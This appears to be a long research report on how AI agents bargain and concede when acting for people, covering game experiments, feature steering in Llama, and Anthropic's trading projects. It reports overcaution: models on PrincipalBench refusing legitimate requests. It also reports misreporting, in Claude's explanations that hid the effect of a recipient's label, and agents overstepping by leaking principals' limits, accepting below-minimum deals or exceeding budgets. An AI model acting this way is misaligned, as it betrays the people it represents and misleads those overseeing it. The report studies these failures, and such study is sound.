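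The numbers for the largest models are imprecise, because Affonso ran each combination of game and opponent only once for them, and always against fixed strategies such as copying the other player's last move. The trial counts are also inconsistent. Affonso describes one set of 54,560 trials and another of about 3,300, but gives the total as 51,906. All the models played for themselves. Affonso planned variants with different goals but didn't run them at scale. The comparison therefore shows how much developers' models differ, but not what they would do with a user's money.

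There are few ultimatum game results for newer models, and some experiments don't measure what a model offers by default. For example, Yadav and colleagues assigned every agent a character, such as "greedy", before it played.

### Where the generosity could come from

A model that recognises the ultimatum game might repeat a published result. Araujo and Uhlig call this "Parrot Mode" and conclude from the models' stated reasons that it explains little or none of their behaviour. Those reasons are weak evidence, because a model can reproduce a familiar number without mentioning its source. The offers are more informative. People almost never offer more than half, so copying the published averages can't explain Mistral's 62 per cent or the small Llama's 68 per cent. It could explain DeepSeek's consistent offers of half to human responders, and GPT-5 mini's tiny offers could come from recalling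 the theory rather than the experiments.

A broader possibility is that models imitate ordinary human writing, from which they could learn that people share equally without ever having read about the ultimatum game. This also fits offers of half better than offers of 70 or 80 per cent. On its own, it doesn't explain the differences between models, because developers train them on broadly similar text. Affonso makes this argument about cooperation, attributing models' similar performance in competitive games to the shared text and the large differences in how they cooperate to each developer's later training.

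That would point to preference training, but neither paper can isolate its effect. Five of Araujo and Uhlig's six models had extra training to follow instructions, and the sixth, DeepSeek's, learned from the outputs of a larger reasoning model, so none of the six shows how a model behaves before such training. Affonso compares finished products that also differ in size, training text and date. Developers don't describe each version's training in enough detail for an outsider to isolate one stage. Affonso does cite work by Cheung and colleagues, who compared models with their untuned versions. They found that preference training amplified some biases in moral decisions, such as a preference for doing nothing over doing harm, but that result doesn't cover how models divide money.

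Training on human ratings could explain why the large Llama gives away its own $10 but tells a user to keep nearly all of theirs. Raters may like a model that is generous with its own money and also like advice that serves the person asking. Araujo and Uhlig suspect excessive politeness, but that would explain only the generosity.

The remaining possibility is that the model guesses what this user wants. It could reasonably infer that a person who calls the split an economic problem wants the larger share. Such a guess would explain why the model's offer changes when the money is the user's rather than its own. It can't explain offers of 70 per cent on a user's behalf, because hardly any users would want to give a stranger that much.

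Researchers could directly test whether preference training causes models to offer half by giving a model the same four prompts before and after that training. Meta publishes both versions of several Llama models, so researchers wouldn't need a developer's cooperation. If the untuned version already offered half, preference training couldn't have created the tendency, though it might still strengthen it.

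### Changing generosity inside a model

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* looks for the causes of giving in a model's internal activity instead of its training history. In a $100 dictator game with a neutral prompt, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B gave 46.4 per cent on average, well above the 28 per cent that people give. The paper describes this as close to the results of earlier work, including *What Do LLMs Want?*, a 2025 working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City by Cook, Modig, Kazinnik and Palmer on the preferences implied by models' choices. The model gave only slightly more, 49.1 per cent, when the prompt called it "generous", and 22.1 per cent when the prompt called it "selfish".

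As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Each number usually reflects many things at once. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a small separate network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. A feature often corresponds to something recognisable, such as words about equal division.

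To find the relevant features, they subtracted the model's vector for the selfish prompt from its vector for the generous prompt:

δ = h(generous) − h(selfish)

They then scored each feature by how closely its direction matched this difference:

A_i = δ · d_i

Here d_i is the direction of feature i, and the dot is the dot product, which is large when two vectors point the same way and negative when they point in opposite ways. Because a high score might depend on one choice of words, the researchers repeated the calculation with eight other pairs of prompts that used different sums, synonyms such as "prosocial" and "egoistic", and different descriptions of the task. They dropped any feature whose score was weak in any pair or changed sign between pairs, and kept the 2,048 with the highest average scores, about 0.02 per cent of the model's features.

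A feature can accompany generosity without causing it, so the researchers also changed the features while the model was working. In one experiment, they gave the model the generous prompt but replaced the activity of selected features with the values recorded under the selfish prompt. The features with the largest effect were also active in tasks that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics problems. Replacing these 328 features cut giving by 10.3 points. Replacing a similar number of features associated with quick judgements cut it by 1 point, and replacing a random set of the remaining features cut it by 0.6 points. Giving differs by 27 points between the two prompts, so the reasoning-related features account for a little over a third of the difference.

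In another experiment, the researchers combined the feature differences into a single vector f and added it to the model's activity under the neutral prompt:

h′ = h + α·f

A positive α pushed the model towards an even split, and a negative α pushed it towards giving nothing. The same vector, built only from the dictator game, also worked in other games. In the trust game, an investor chooses how much money to send to a second player, the amount grows on the way, and the second player decides how much to return. The model normally invested 16.4 per cent of its money, compared with 43.2 per cent at α = 1 and 2.8 per cent at α = −1. The vector barely changed the model's answers to three short arithmetic puzzles, so it doesn't simply push numbers up or down.

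These interventions show that particular internal features influence how much this model gives, and that the model uses some of the same features in several games. This is evidence against its dictator offer being just a memorised result for that game. In the ultimatum game, the positive push raised both the model's offers as a proposer and the lowest offer it would accept as a responder. A model that had only become kinder to the other player would have accepted lower offers, so the features seem to have more to do with equal shares than with kindness.

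The paper doesn't show where the features came from, because it studies one finished model and doesn't compare stages of training. The researchers also found the features by telling the model to be generous or selfish, so some of them may help it follow such an instruction without contributing to its usual behaviour. This is less of a worry because the vector had an effect under the neutral prompt. But the model was always dividing its own money, and nobody has shown with this method that the same features affect the split when a model divides a user's money.

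### Who receives the money

In Araujo and Uhlig's experiment, describing the responder as a person instead of an AI raised DeepSeek's offer by 27 points and lowered Gemma's by 24. Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that models also distinguish between one AI and another. They measured "welfare regard", defined as a disposition to consider how one's actions might benefit or harm others for their own sake. Their tests can detect only behaviour that looks like this disposition. Every recipient was another AI model, so the results are not direct evidence of how a delegate would treat a human counterparty.

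Researchers tested Grok 4.3, Kimi K3, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in seven work settings. In one setting, an agent has queued enough computing jobs to fill a shared server until its deadline. A second agent arrives and can't run anything unless the first gives up some of its places in the queue. This is closer to a delegate's situation than a dictator game is, because the agent gives up progress on a task that somebody else assigned to it. Grok gave up places most often, followed by GPT, then Claude, Gemini and Kimi. The differences were modest, with 17 points between the highest and the lowest.

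The ranking was very different when the agent could offer comfort. In a setting where a subordinate agent received abusive comments on its work, Claude comforted it most often and Grok almost never did. Across the settings, Claude was more inclined to offer encouragement than resources, and GPT was the opposite. A principal therefore can't use a delegate's sympathetic tone to predict how much it will concede.

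The recipient's name made a large difference to sharing when agents competed for supplies. Cassel and colleagues varied the name shown to Claude independently of the actual model. Claude shared resources 51 per cent of the time when GPT-5.5 was labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, and 15 per cent of the time when Claude Opus 4.8 was labelled as GPT-5.5. Only the label had a clear effect. Claude rarely mentioned it when explaining its decisions. It usually described sharing with a supposed Claude as efficient, and refusing a supposed outsider as a way to concentrate on its own task. A principal reading either explanation would have no reason to suspect that the other agent's name had affected the decision.

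Not every model favoured its own kind. Gemini did on average, but Grok treated other Grok models worse than it treated the rest. Claude's concern also rose with the apparent size of the recipient. When users asked it to design potentially distressing experiments on 66 different models, it raised more concerns about the larger ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86 between size and concern. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the two orderings matched exactly.)

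Expressed distress also had a strong effect. Cassel and colleagues gave Claude a choice between continuing its own task and abandoning it to help another agent. Claude kept working when the other agent's message showed no distress or moderate distress, but nearly always switched when it showed high distress. In a negotiation, the opposing agent could write such a message even if nothing was wrong.

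Some of this sensitivity is reasonable. Claude was less willing to step into a hostile conversation between two agents when doing so meant leaving more conversations unreviewed. The effect of the label is harder to defend. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender whose agent offers less credit to customers represented by GPT than to those represented by Claude. The customers would be treated unequally because of the software they happened to use. The lender could lose as well, if its agent gave a borrower better terms because of the borrower's software.

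## Concessions over many rounds of negotiation

In the ultimatum game, both players know how much money there is to split, and the game ends after one offer. Someone selling a car doesn't know how much the buyer would pay, or even whether a deal is possible. Each side has a private reservation price, the worst price it would accept. The seller starts above its own reservation price, the buyer starts below its own, and they exchange counter-offers until one accepts or walks away. Either can also apply pressure. A buyer, for example, might claim to have another car to see that afternoon.

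A delegate in this position doesn't know how large the surplus is, so it can't propose half of it. The closest it can get is to split the gap between the two offers, which sounds fair whatever the offers are but rewards whoever opened more aggressively. In the earlier example, the seller won't go below $12,000 and the buyer will pay up to $14,000. If the seller asks for $15,000 and the buyer offers $11,000, the midpoint is $13,000 and each gains $1,000. If the seller asks for $16,000 instead, the midpoint is $13,500, and the seller gains $1,500 while the buyer gains $500.

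The pace of concessions matters too. In the next table, the two sides start at $15,000 and $11,000 and meet after five rounds.

| Seller comes down each round by | Buyer goes up each round by | Final price | Seller's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | $400 | $13,000 | 50% |
| $500 | $300 | $12,500 | 25% |
| $600 | $200 | $12,000 | 0% |

Between the first row and the second, each side's step changes by only $100, less than 1 per cent of the price, but the seller's gain halves. A principal who saw only the final price might not notice.

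Some concession is still good bargaining, since a seller who never moves from $15,000 loses a sale that could have been worth $1,000 or more. But if the buyer's limit were $11,000, there would be no surplus, and the seller's delegate should walk away.

### People and models in the same trading game

In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had people, language models and purpose-built statistical agents play the same game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody, but each player has private values for the other colours, between 10 cents and $1 per chip. On each of nine turns, one player offers chips of one colour in exchange for chips of another, and the other two decide whether to accept. If both accept, one is picked at random to make the trade.

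The researchers recruited 216 people, who played 144 games in groups of three and were paid according to their gains. They then replayed every game, with the same starting values, using groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent assigns probabilities to the other players' possible values, rules out any that are inconsistent with an acceptance or a refusal, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

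These are the results for the version with three colours:

| Players | Group's surplus as a share of the maximum | Proposer's average gain from an accepted offer | Chips given for each chip received |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59% | $1.21 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.39 |
| Bayesian agents | 80% | $3.17 | 0.94 |

GPT-4o did about as well as people on the first measure, which adds up the gains of all three players. That total can't show concessions, because whatever one GPT-4o agent gave away, another received. The proposer's own gain is more informative, and people gained almost three times as much from an accepted offer as GPT-4o did. In the game with two colours, Gemini's accepted offers cost the proposer 31 cents on average. The models had been prompted to make as much money as possible and never to propose a trade at a loss, so they weren't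 representing a generous principal.

In the version of their paper presented at a 2026 conference, Qian and colleagues report that other models usually accepted these concessionary offers, while people more often refused one another's. Bayesian agents asked for the most and were often refused.

Fairness norms explain only part of how people bargained. Qian and colleagues attribute the human pattern to these norms because people's offers clustered around one chip for one chip and many participants mentioned fairness and cooperation afterwards. But the same chip can be worth 10 cents to one player and $1 to another, so equal numbers of chips don't mean equal gains. When participants described their strategies, twice as many answers mentioned profit as collaboration (112 against 56). Refused offers would also have earned the proposer more than accepted ones ($1.83 against $1.21). People seem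 to have followed a convention of trading equal numbers of chips while still trying to make money, and their offers were refused partly because they asked for more.

Conceding is therefore different from being fair. A fair delegate has some standard, such as equal gains, and rejects a deal that falls too far short of it, whereas a conceding delegate moves towards whatever the other side will accept. The two may reach the same price against a reasonable counterparty, but the conceding delegate gets much less than half the gains against a greedy one, which would badly serve a principal who wanted a fair deal.

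Weak skill can also look like a norm of equality, as it probably did in two smaller models that Qian and colleagues tried, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini. About 90 per cent of these models' offers were one chip for one chip, which made them the most even-handed players in the study by that measure. But their offers earned them almost nothing, and Qian and colleagues left them out of the main comparison because they couldn't carry out basic profitable trades.

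Qian and colleagues say their results can't show whether the two main models' behavior comes from social norms or from limits in reasoning. They suggest that the models may have learned from cooperative dialogues, had too little feedback about outcomes, or acquired a dislike of unequal results. The last explanation fits worst, since the models showed no attachment to equal exchange. Making offers that lose money, despite explicit instructions, suggests weak skill, while preferring offers that others will accept suggests eagerness to agree.

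Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may bargain better. *PieArena* (2026) compares language-model agents with 167 human negotiation sessions at a business school, using the type of case the school itself uses. It reports that the best agents now negotiate at the level of MBA students.

### Fifteen thousand price negotiations

In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how concessions affect the price. They had five models buy and sell products listed on Craigslist and Amazon. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself, over the same 600 listings, for a total of 15,000 negotiations. The seller posted a price, and the two sides then had up to ten rounds to negotiate. Agents made binding offers through a separate command, so these could not be confused with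 prices mentioned in conversation.

The prompts gave each agent a private limit, told it to maximise its gain and coached it in hard bargaining, including aggressive opening offers, gradual concessions and walking away. Any soft bargaining in the results therefore occurred despite this coaching.

The next table covers the 400 listings where a profitable deal was possible. The second and fourth columns of figures count a failed negotiation as zero, which is closer to what a principal cares about.

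| Model | Buyer's share of the surplus, deals only | Buyer's share, failures as zero | Seller's share, deals only | Seller's share, failures as zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 47% | 46% | 77% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 43% | 73% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35% | 33% | 50% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 32% | 58% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 21% | 58% | 55% |

Sellers usually did better than buyers, probably because they named the first price. Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded the most as a buyer. In each round it gave up 67 per cent of the distance between its last offer and its limit, compared with 47 per cent for o3, and it finished in fewer rounds than any other buyer. Despite these concessions, it closed the fewest deals, 86 per cent compared with 98 per cent for o3.

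These figures don't suggest a norm of equality. A buyer with such a norm would have resisted taking a quarter of the surplus, and a seller with one would have settled nearer to half than 58 per cent. Flash's share as a buyer also rose from 17 per cent on the cheapest items to 30 per cent on the most expensive, where there was more room for error. Weak skill in one role is the better explanation. (With only five models, though, the pace of concessions can't be separated from everything else that distinguishes Flash from o3.)

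When DeepSeek V3 negotiated with itself, the buyer got 48.5 per cent and the seller 51.5. But when the buyer was o3, a stronger bargainer, DeepSeek kept only 38 per cent as the seller. The nearly even split came from the two sides being equally matched, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek is fairer.

o3 didn't win by refusing to concede. As a seller it conceded faster than any other model, but it opened at about three times its reservation price, while the others opened at about twice theirs. Like the seller who asked for $16,000 in the car example, it could afford to be generous with its later steps.

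The other 200 listings had no surplus, so any deal would lose money for one side and the right outcome was no deal. GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 2.3 per cent of these negotiations and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 1.9 per cent. Against o3 alone, the rates were 11.5 and 9.5 per cent. The overall rates are averages over five opponents and are one fifth of the o3 rates, so neither model sold at a loss to anyone except o3. Both models seem to have given way under pressure from a strong opponent, despite an explicit rule against loss-making deals. This is more likely than a general problem with arithmetic, which would have shown up against other buyers too.

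Other experiments with unequal opponents also find that the weaker agent's principal gets a worse deal. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* describes research published as *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), in which buyers with weaker agents paid around 2 per cent more than they did when the agents were equally capable. On the $13,000 car, that would be $260, more than a quarter of the buyer's $1,000 gain. This reflects a difference in skill and is little evidence of what either agent considers fair.

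The same research found that some agents exceeded their users' budgets. One user hoped to spend $500 on an iPhone that usually cost about $1,000, and the agent bought it for $900. A fairness norm is unlikely to explain this, because a buyer who wants to be fair to the seller still has only $500 to spend. The agent may have lost track of the limit or treated buying at a discount as success, but one case isn't enough to tell which.

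Not every study finds that models bargain softly. *LLM Rationalis?* compares four models with human negotiators and reports that the models settle at one extreme or the other of the range where agreement is possible, however much leverage they have. The human negotiators adapted to the situation and to what they could infer about their opponent. An agent that bargains the same way from a strong position as from a weak one has a skill problem, whichever extreme it settles at.

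### Supply contracts and the equilibrium benchmark

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) tests delegates on a bargaining problem that economists have already solved, so it can compare them with perfectly rational agents, not just with other models or people. A buyer with private information about demand negotiates with a seller who lacks it, and they must agree on a quantity and a payment. The benchmark is the perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each side follows its best plan given its beliefs and revises those beliefs as offers arrive. Every agent's goal is its principal's profit, so a generous offer can't reflect a principal's wish to be fair.

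Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The agents agreed 98.9 per cent of the time and achieved 95.4 per cent of the largest possible surplus, before accounting for delay. But they were slow, taking 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the equilibrium. Under the study's assumptions about impatience, this delay destroyed between 21 and 34 per cent of the surplus. Liang and Xu treat those assumptions as a stress test. Software can exchange two more offers in seconds, so the actual loss may be far lower.

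The other shortfall was that the weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations. The middle tier did so in 0.6 per cent and the strongest never did. The strongest models also negotiated for slightly longer than the weakest (3.25 rounds against 2.75) and achieved more of the surplus (98.9 per cent against 91.0). The weak models apparently settled too soon on poor terms. The problem seems to come from a lack of skill, since it nearly vanishes in more capable models.

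Capability didn't determine who got the surplus, however. When models negotiated with copies of themselves, the buyer received 40 per cent on average with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. Google's average doesn't show that its models have a norm of equal division. A model with a firm norm of equality would stay near half in both roles, but when the strongest Gemini model faced other companies' models, it took 67 per cent of the surplus as a buyer and 48 per cent as a seller.

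Qwen's strongest model had the opposite weakness. It performed well on the capability measures but kept only 27 per cent of the surplus when it sold to another company's model. Qwen buyers did very well against Qwen sellers, which fits a model that concedes too much as a seller better than one that is generous on principle. The study doesn't establish why. A firm that tested Qwen only as a buyer would be misled about how it sells.

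There is also no general rule about which role is harder. Sellers did better in the Yale experiment, while Liang and Xu cite work by Hasija and Castillo in which agents did better as buyers than as suppliers. Among models from the same company, the more capable one tended to get more, as it did in Anthropic's Project Deal, where Claude agents traded employees' belongings. The strongest influence on the division was the level of patience specified in each agent's prompt, which the principal chooses.

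### Treating the counterparty as the person to please

A delegate that keeps a chatbot's habit of satisfying whoever is talking to it will try to please the counterparty at the principal's expense. Li and Shi connect this to sycophancy, models' tendency to defer to the current speaker. Sycophancy leads a model to give flattering or inaccurate answers in a two-person conversation and to make concessions in a negotiation.

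Li and Shi illustrate this with a car sale. The owner tells the agent to ask for $15,000, accept no less than $12,000, and reveal neither that minimum nor her wish to sell. When the buyer asks for the lowest acceptable price, the agent names $12,000. The buyer then makes a final offer of $11,500 in cash. The agent accepts, although this is $500 below the owner's minimum, and adds that she seems motivated to sell. Neither the buyer nor the agent appeals to fairness.

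Anthropic observed something similar in *Project Vend* (2025), in which a Claude model ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month, with instructions to make a profit. Customers talked the model into issuing discount codes, and it gave some items away. When one customer pointed out that an employee discount made little sense because nearly all the customers were employees, the model announced that it would end the discounts, but it resumed them within days. It also sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, and the shop lost money.

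The model seems to have given the discounts out of eagerness to please, since it had already accepted that they were bad for the business. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. Selling the cubes below cost came at least partly from poor business skill. Neither mistake resembles an attempt to divide a surplus equally. The model is also several generations old.

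To measure this kind of failure, Li and Shi built PrincipalBench, a set of conversations in which a counterparty tries to extract information or concessions from an agent. They ran 13 models through 36 core scenarios under three prompts and counted how often each model harmed its principal. Nine models, including versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, did so in at most 19.5 per cent of conversations. The rates for the other four were 46 per cent for GLM-4.6, 54 per cent for GPT-5 mini, 71 per cent for GPT-5 and 75 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B.

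The benchmark counts refusals of legitimate requests as harm, so these scores don't show only how often models give in to pressure. The three models with the worst scores refused such requests in 67 per cent of conversations, leaked something they were supposed to withhold in 3 per cent, and almost never revealed a private limit. Agents this guarded serve their principals poorly, for instance by refusing to help write an email, but they don't give their principals' money away.

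The nine better models are more relevant to concessions. On the core scenarios, they leaked information in 12 per cent of conversations and revealed a private limit in 2 per cent. On 24 new scenarios, those figures rose to 18 and 9 per cent. A counterparty who learns a seller's limit can offer that amount and take the whole surplus, so even 9 per cent is serious for a company that negotiates thousands of contracts. The counterparties were language models playing assigned characters, and skilled human negotiators might do better against these agents. PrincipalBench is good evidence of disloyalty under pressure, but it doesn't measure how models tend to divide money.

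A delegate can be friendly to the counterparty and still hold to its principal's price. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025) analyses more than 180,000 negotiations between agents whose prompts came from competitors in an international contest. Warm agents did better on all the main measures of performance, while dominant agents were especially good at claiming value for themselves.

Training can push a model towards agreement or away from it. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small Qwen models to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1, which roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus but led to fewer deals. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding the models for their results in negotiations against GPT-4.1. The models closed more deals again but lost some of the surplus they had gained. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, which didn't distinguish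 between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. The result shows how a reward that favours agreement can produce a delegate that concedes too much, although this wasn't preference training based on human ratings.

Correcting the tendency can cause other problems. According to Li and Shi, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 partly on business skills and on resisting adversarial agents, then found that this had contributed to dishonest behaviour. It dropped that training for Opus 4.8, which was more honest but, in Anthropic's words, "less able to negotiate good deals" and easier to scam.

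## How far instructions move the agent

The simplest remedy for an agent that concedes too much is to add an instruction such as "Get the best price you can, and don't worry about the other side." If the agent then stops being generous, its generosity was a default, and only principals who didn't think to add the instruction lose money. If it keeps conceding, its habits override the principal's wishes, and even principals who give careful instructions lose money.

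An instruction can also work partway. In the dictator game with Llama 3.1 8B, the model gave away 46.4 per cent under a neutral prompt and 22.1 per cent when the prompt called it "selfish". A principal who cares only about money would want it to give nothing, so the instruction covered this much of the distance:

(46.4 − 22.1) / (46.4 − 0) = 52 per cent

A fairness norm that gave way completely to instructions would score 100 per cent on this measure, and one that completely overrode them would score zero. The 52 per cent may understate how far a user could move the model, because "selfish" is vague and a selfish person might still give a little. A plain request to keep everything might have moved it further.

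*Agentic Interactions* (Imas, Lee and Misra) describes a chain from the principal to an instruction, then to the agent, its action and the outcome. Suppose the owner of the $12,000 car wants as much money as she can get. She may write only "sell my car for a good price", which omits most of what she wants. The model may take "a good price" to mean one that is fair to both sides. Or it may understand her but bargain poorly and open too low. The car could sell for $12,500 in any of these cases. The model has overridden her only if it understood what she wanted, had the skill to get it, and still conceded the money to the buyer.

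### What principals write

In most experiments on delegates, researchers write the prompts. Imas and colleagues instead had participants in an experimental market write instructions for agents that bought and sold for them. The researchers then compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting.

*Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that the agents' results were, if anything, more spread out than people's, even though all the agents ran on the same model. To check whether this was due to luck in who met whom, the researchers matched the same agents with different counterparties. The differences still depended on who had written the instructions, which mattered as much as the information or code that the agents shared, and often more.

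The agents had no information about the people who wrote their instructions, yet the writers' gender and personality helped predict the results, presumably because they affected what people wrote. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between people, so skill at haggling in person may not carry over to instructing an agent. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent in line with one's own goals "machine fluency", and found that it varied a lot from person to person. They also warn of "specification hazard", which seems to be the risk that the written instruction doesn't capture what the principal wants.

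Differences in instructions make it harder to show that a model is imposing its own idea of fairness. Suppose one user writes "be reasonable" and another writes "open at $15,000 and don't go below $13,500". If the first user's agent splits the surplus evenly, it may have done what it was asked, though that user might still feel that it gave the money away.

### Bargaining styles in Project Deal

Anthropic's experiments, by contrast, seem to show that instructions have a small effect. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which Claude agents traded the belongings of 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office in December 2025. Claude first interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, their prices and how the agent should negotiate. Anthropic used the answers to write instructions for each agent and gave it $100 to spend. The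 agents then posted listings and haggled on the company's Slack without checking back with anyone. In the market whose trades people carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

Anthropic ran four copies of this market. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Because this assignment was random, differences between the models' results are unlikely to come from differences between the people. Bargaining styles were not assigned at random, so the comparison of styles is weaker.

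| Comparison | Difference in price |
|---|---|
| Opus instead of Haiku sells the same item, mixed markets only | $3.64 higher |
| Opus instead of Haiku sells the same item, all four markets | $2.68 higher |
| Opus instead of Haiku buys the same item, all four markets | $2.45 lower |
| Seller asked for aggressive bargaining | About $6 higher |
| The same, after accounting for the seller's asking price | No significant difference |
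| Buyer asked for aggressive bargaining | No significant difference |

The median price was $12, so a seller's gain of $2.68 is more than a fifth of the typical price. People also completed about two more deals on average when Opus bargained for them.

Some of Opus's advantage over Haiku came from decisions the instructions left open. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and competing buyers pushed the price up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and sold it for $35. Both models worked from the same interview with the owner, so they must have chosen the different opening prices themselves.

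In one market, the seller's Opus agent asked for $75 for a broken folding bike, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they agreed to split the difference at $65. When Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer, it got $38. Splitting the difference suited the seller in the first sale because the Opus agent had opened high.

The participants didn't notice that Haiku had done worse. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Anthropic also asked them to rank their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a third of the time. A user who can't tell that an agent did badly has no reason to rewrite its instructions.

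People asked for very different bargaining styles. One participant wanted colleagues to think of him as nice rather than as a haggler, while another told his agent to negotiate hard and start with low offers. Anthropic found that aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether items sold, on sale prices after accounting for asking prices, or on what buyers paid. If so, the agents may have served a principal who wanted to be generous no better than one who wanted to win.

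However, the asking price is itself an instruction. Aggressive sellers had named prices about $26 higher in their interviews, which explains nearly all of the extra $6 they received. Some may have owned more valuable things. Others may have asked for more because they meant to bargain hard, in which case controlling for the asking price removes the most useful part of an aggressive brief from the comparison. The analysis can't separate these possibilities. It supports only the conclusion that, for a given asking price, Anthropic detected no effect from telling Claude to be tough among 69 people.

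Anthropic doesn't think the agents were simply bad at following instructions, and points to a participant who asked his agent to act like a down-on-his-luck cowboy. The agent did so throughout, even while haggling over the bike. But a model can adopt a cowboy's voice without changing its offers. The example shows that Claude follows instructions about tone, which is much easier than turning "negotiate hard" into a better opening price and slower concessions.

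### Books for everybody in Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (24 September 2026) is a more controlled sequel. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away and spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read. Their agents then pitched and traded the books on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to go home with a book they would enjoy.

Each participant also ranked ten books, which let Anthropic check how well the agent understood that person's taste. The agent put a pair of books in the same order as its person 61 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short conversation, but an agent told to get the best book often didn't know which book that was. Misjudging the benefits also makes it harder to divide them fairly. Anthropic concluded that the agents traded well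 and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about their participants.

Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected an agent's results more than the instructions did. Realtid's Swedish news article *AI ska förhandla din lön* gives details from Anthropic's full report, which covered 201 participants. Anthropic told half of the agents to be ruthless and the other half also to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. Switching an agent from Haiku to Opus improved its result by about 0.12, six times as much.

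If the scale ran in equal steps from a person's least favourite of ten books to their favourite, one place in the ranking would be worth 0.11. The cooperative instruction would then have lowered the result for an agent's owner by about a fifth of a place on average, and the weaker model would have lowered it by about one place.

Agents' behaviour can change clearly even when the average result barely moves. The Insider's *Anthropic научит ИИ-агентов самостоятельно заключать сделки и разрешать споры с компаниями*, which draws on reporting by the *Financial Times*, says that the cooperative agents sometimes knowingly accepted worse trades so that every participant would get a book. The small difference in results suggests that these sacrifices were either uncommon or minor. If each sacrifice meant a result one place lower in the ranking, a gap of 0.02 would correspond to about one sacrifice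 for every five or six agents.

These trades are the closest real-world case of imposed fairness so far, because a person went home with a book they liked less so that somebody else could benefit. The generosity came at least partly from Anthropic's instructions, which the agents followed. It is also uncertain whether it went against the participants' wishes, since an interview about what somebody likes to read doesn't show how much they care about what others get. People who bring a book to an office swap may well want their colleagues to go home happy, in which case the agents were representing them.

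Project Swap therefore supports the claim that instructions can create generosity more strongly than the claim that they can't remove it. With the same models, adding a sentence about other people's books apparently changed which trades agents would accept. A user who sees only the final trade can't tell whether it resulted from the model's training or from a sentence a company added.

Swapping books also leaves less room for hard bargaining than negotiating over money does. A ruthless seller can ask for another $10, but a ruthless agent in a book swap has to find somebody who wants its book and has one that its owner would like. That limits how far any instruction could raise its score, so the 0.02 may not carry over to rents or salaries.

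*Advancing AI Negotiations* found that warm agents did better than others in an international contest, whereas ruthless agents came out slightly ahead in the book swap. These findings conflict less than they appear to, because warmth in the contest was a way of talking, and a warm agent could still try to get the best deal for its side. Anthropic's cooperative agents had an additional goal, which sometimes required them to give something up.

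### Patience, numbers and rules

In the supply-contract negotiations, the prompt had a much larger effect. According to Liang and Xu, the patience figures in the prompts account for 90 per cent of the explained variation in how agents divided the surplus. The model's capability, the buyer's private information and who made the first proposal together account for the other 10 per cent.

A simpler bargaining model, which the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, explains why patience is so powerful. Agents A and B take turns proposing how to divide $1. For each agent, δ is the fraction of its value that a dollar keeps when it arrives one round later, so a more patient agent has a higher δ. Let x be the share that A gets when A proposes. If B refuses, B proposes next and has to offer A at least δ_A·x, because A could otherwise wait a round and get x. That leaves B with 1 − δ_A·x, which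 is worth δ_B(1 − δ_A·x) one round earlier. A offers exactly that much and keeps the rest:

x = 1 − δ_B(1 − δ_A·x), which gives x = (1 − δ_B) / (1 − δ_A·δ_B)

| A's δ | B's δ | A's share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 53% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 36% |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 69% |

When a person bargains, δ is a fact about how much they lose by waiting, but a principal who uses a delegate can choose the δ that goes in the prompt. A firm whose true δ is 0.80 could write 0.95 and, if the other side bargained accordingly, receive 69 per cent instead of 36.

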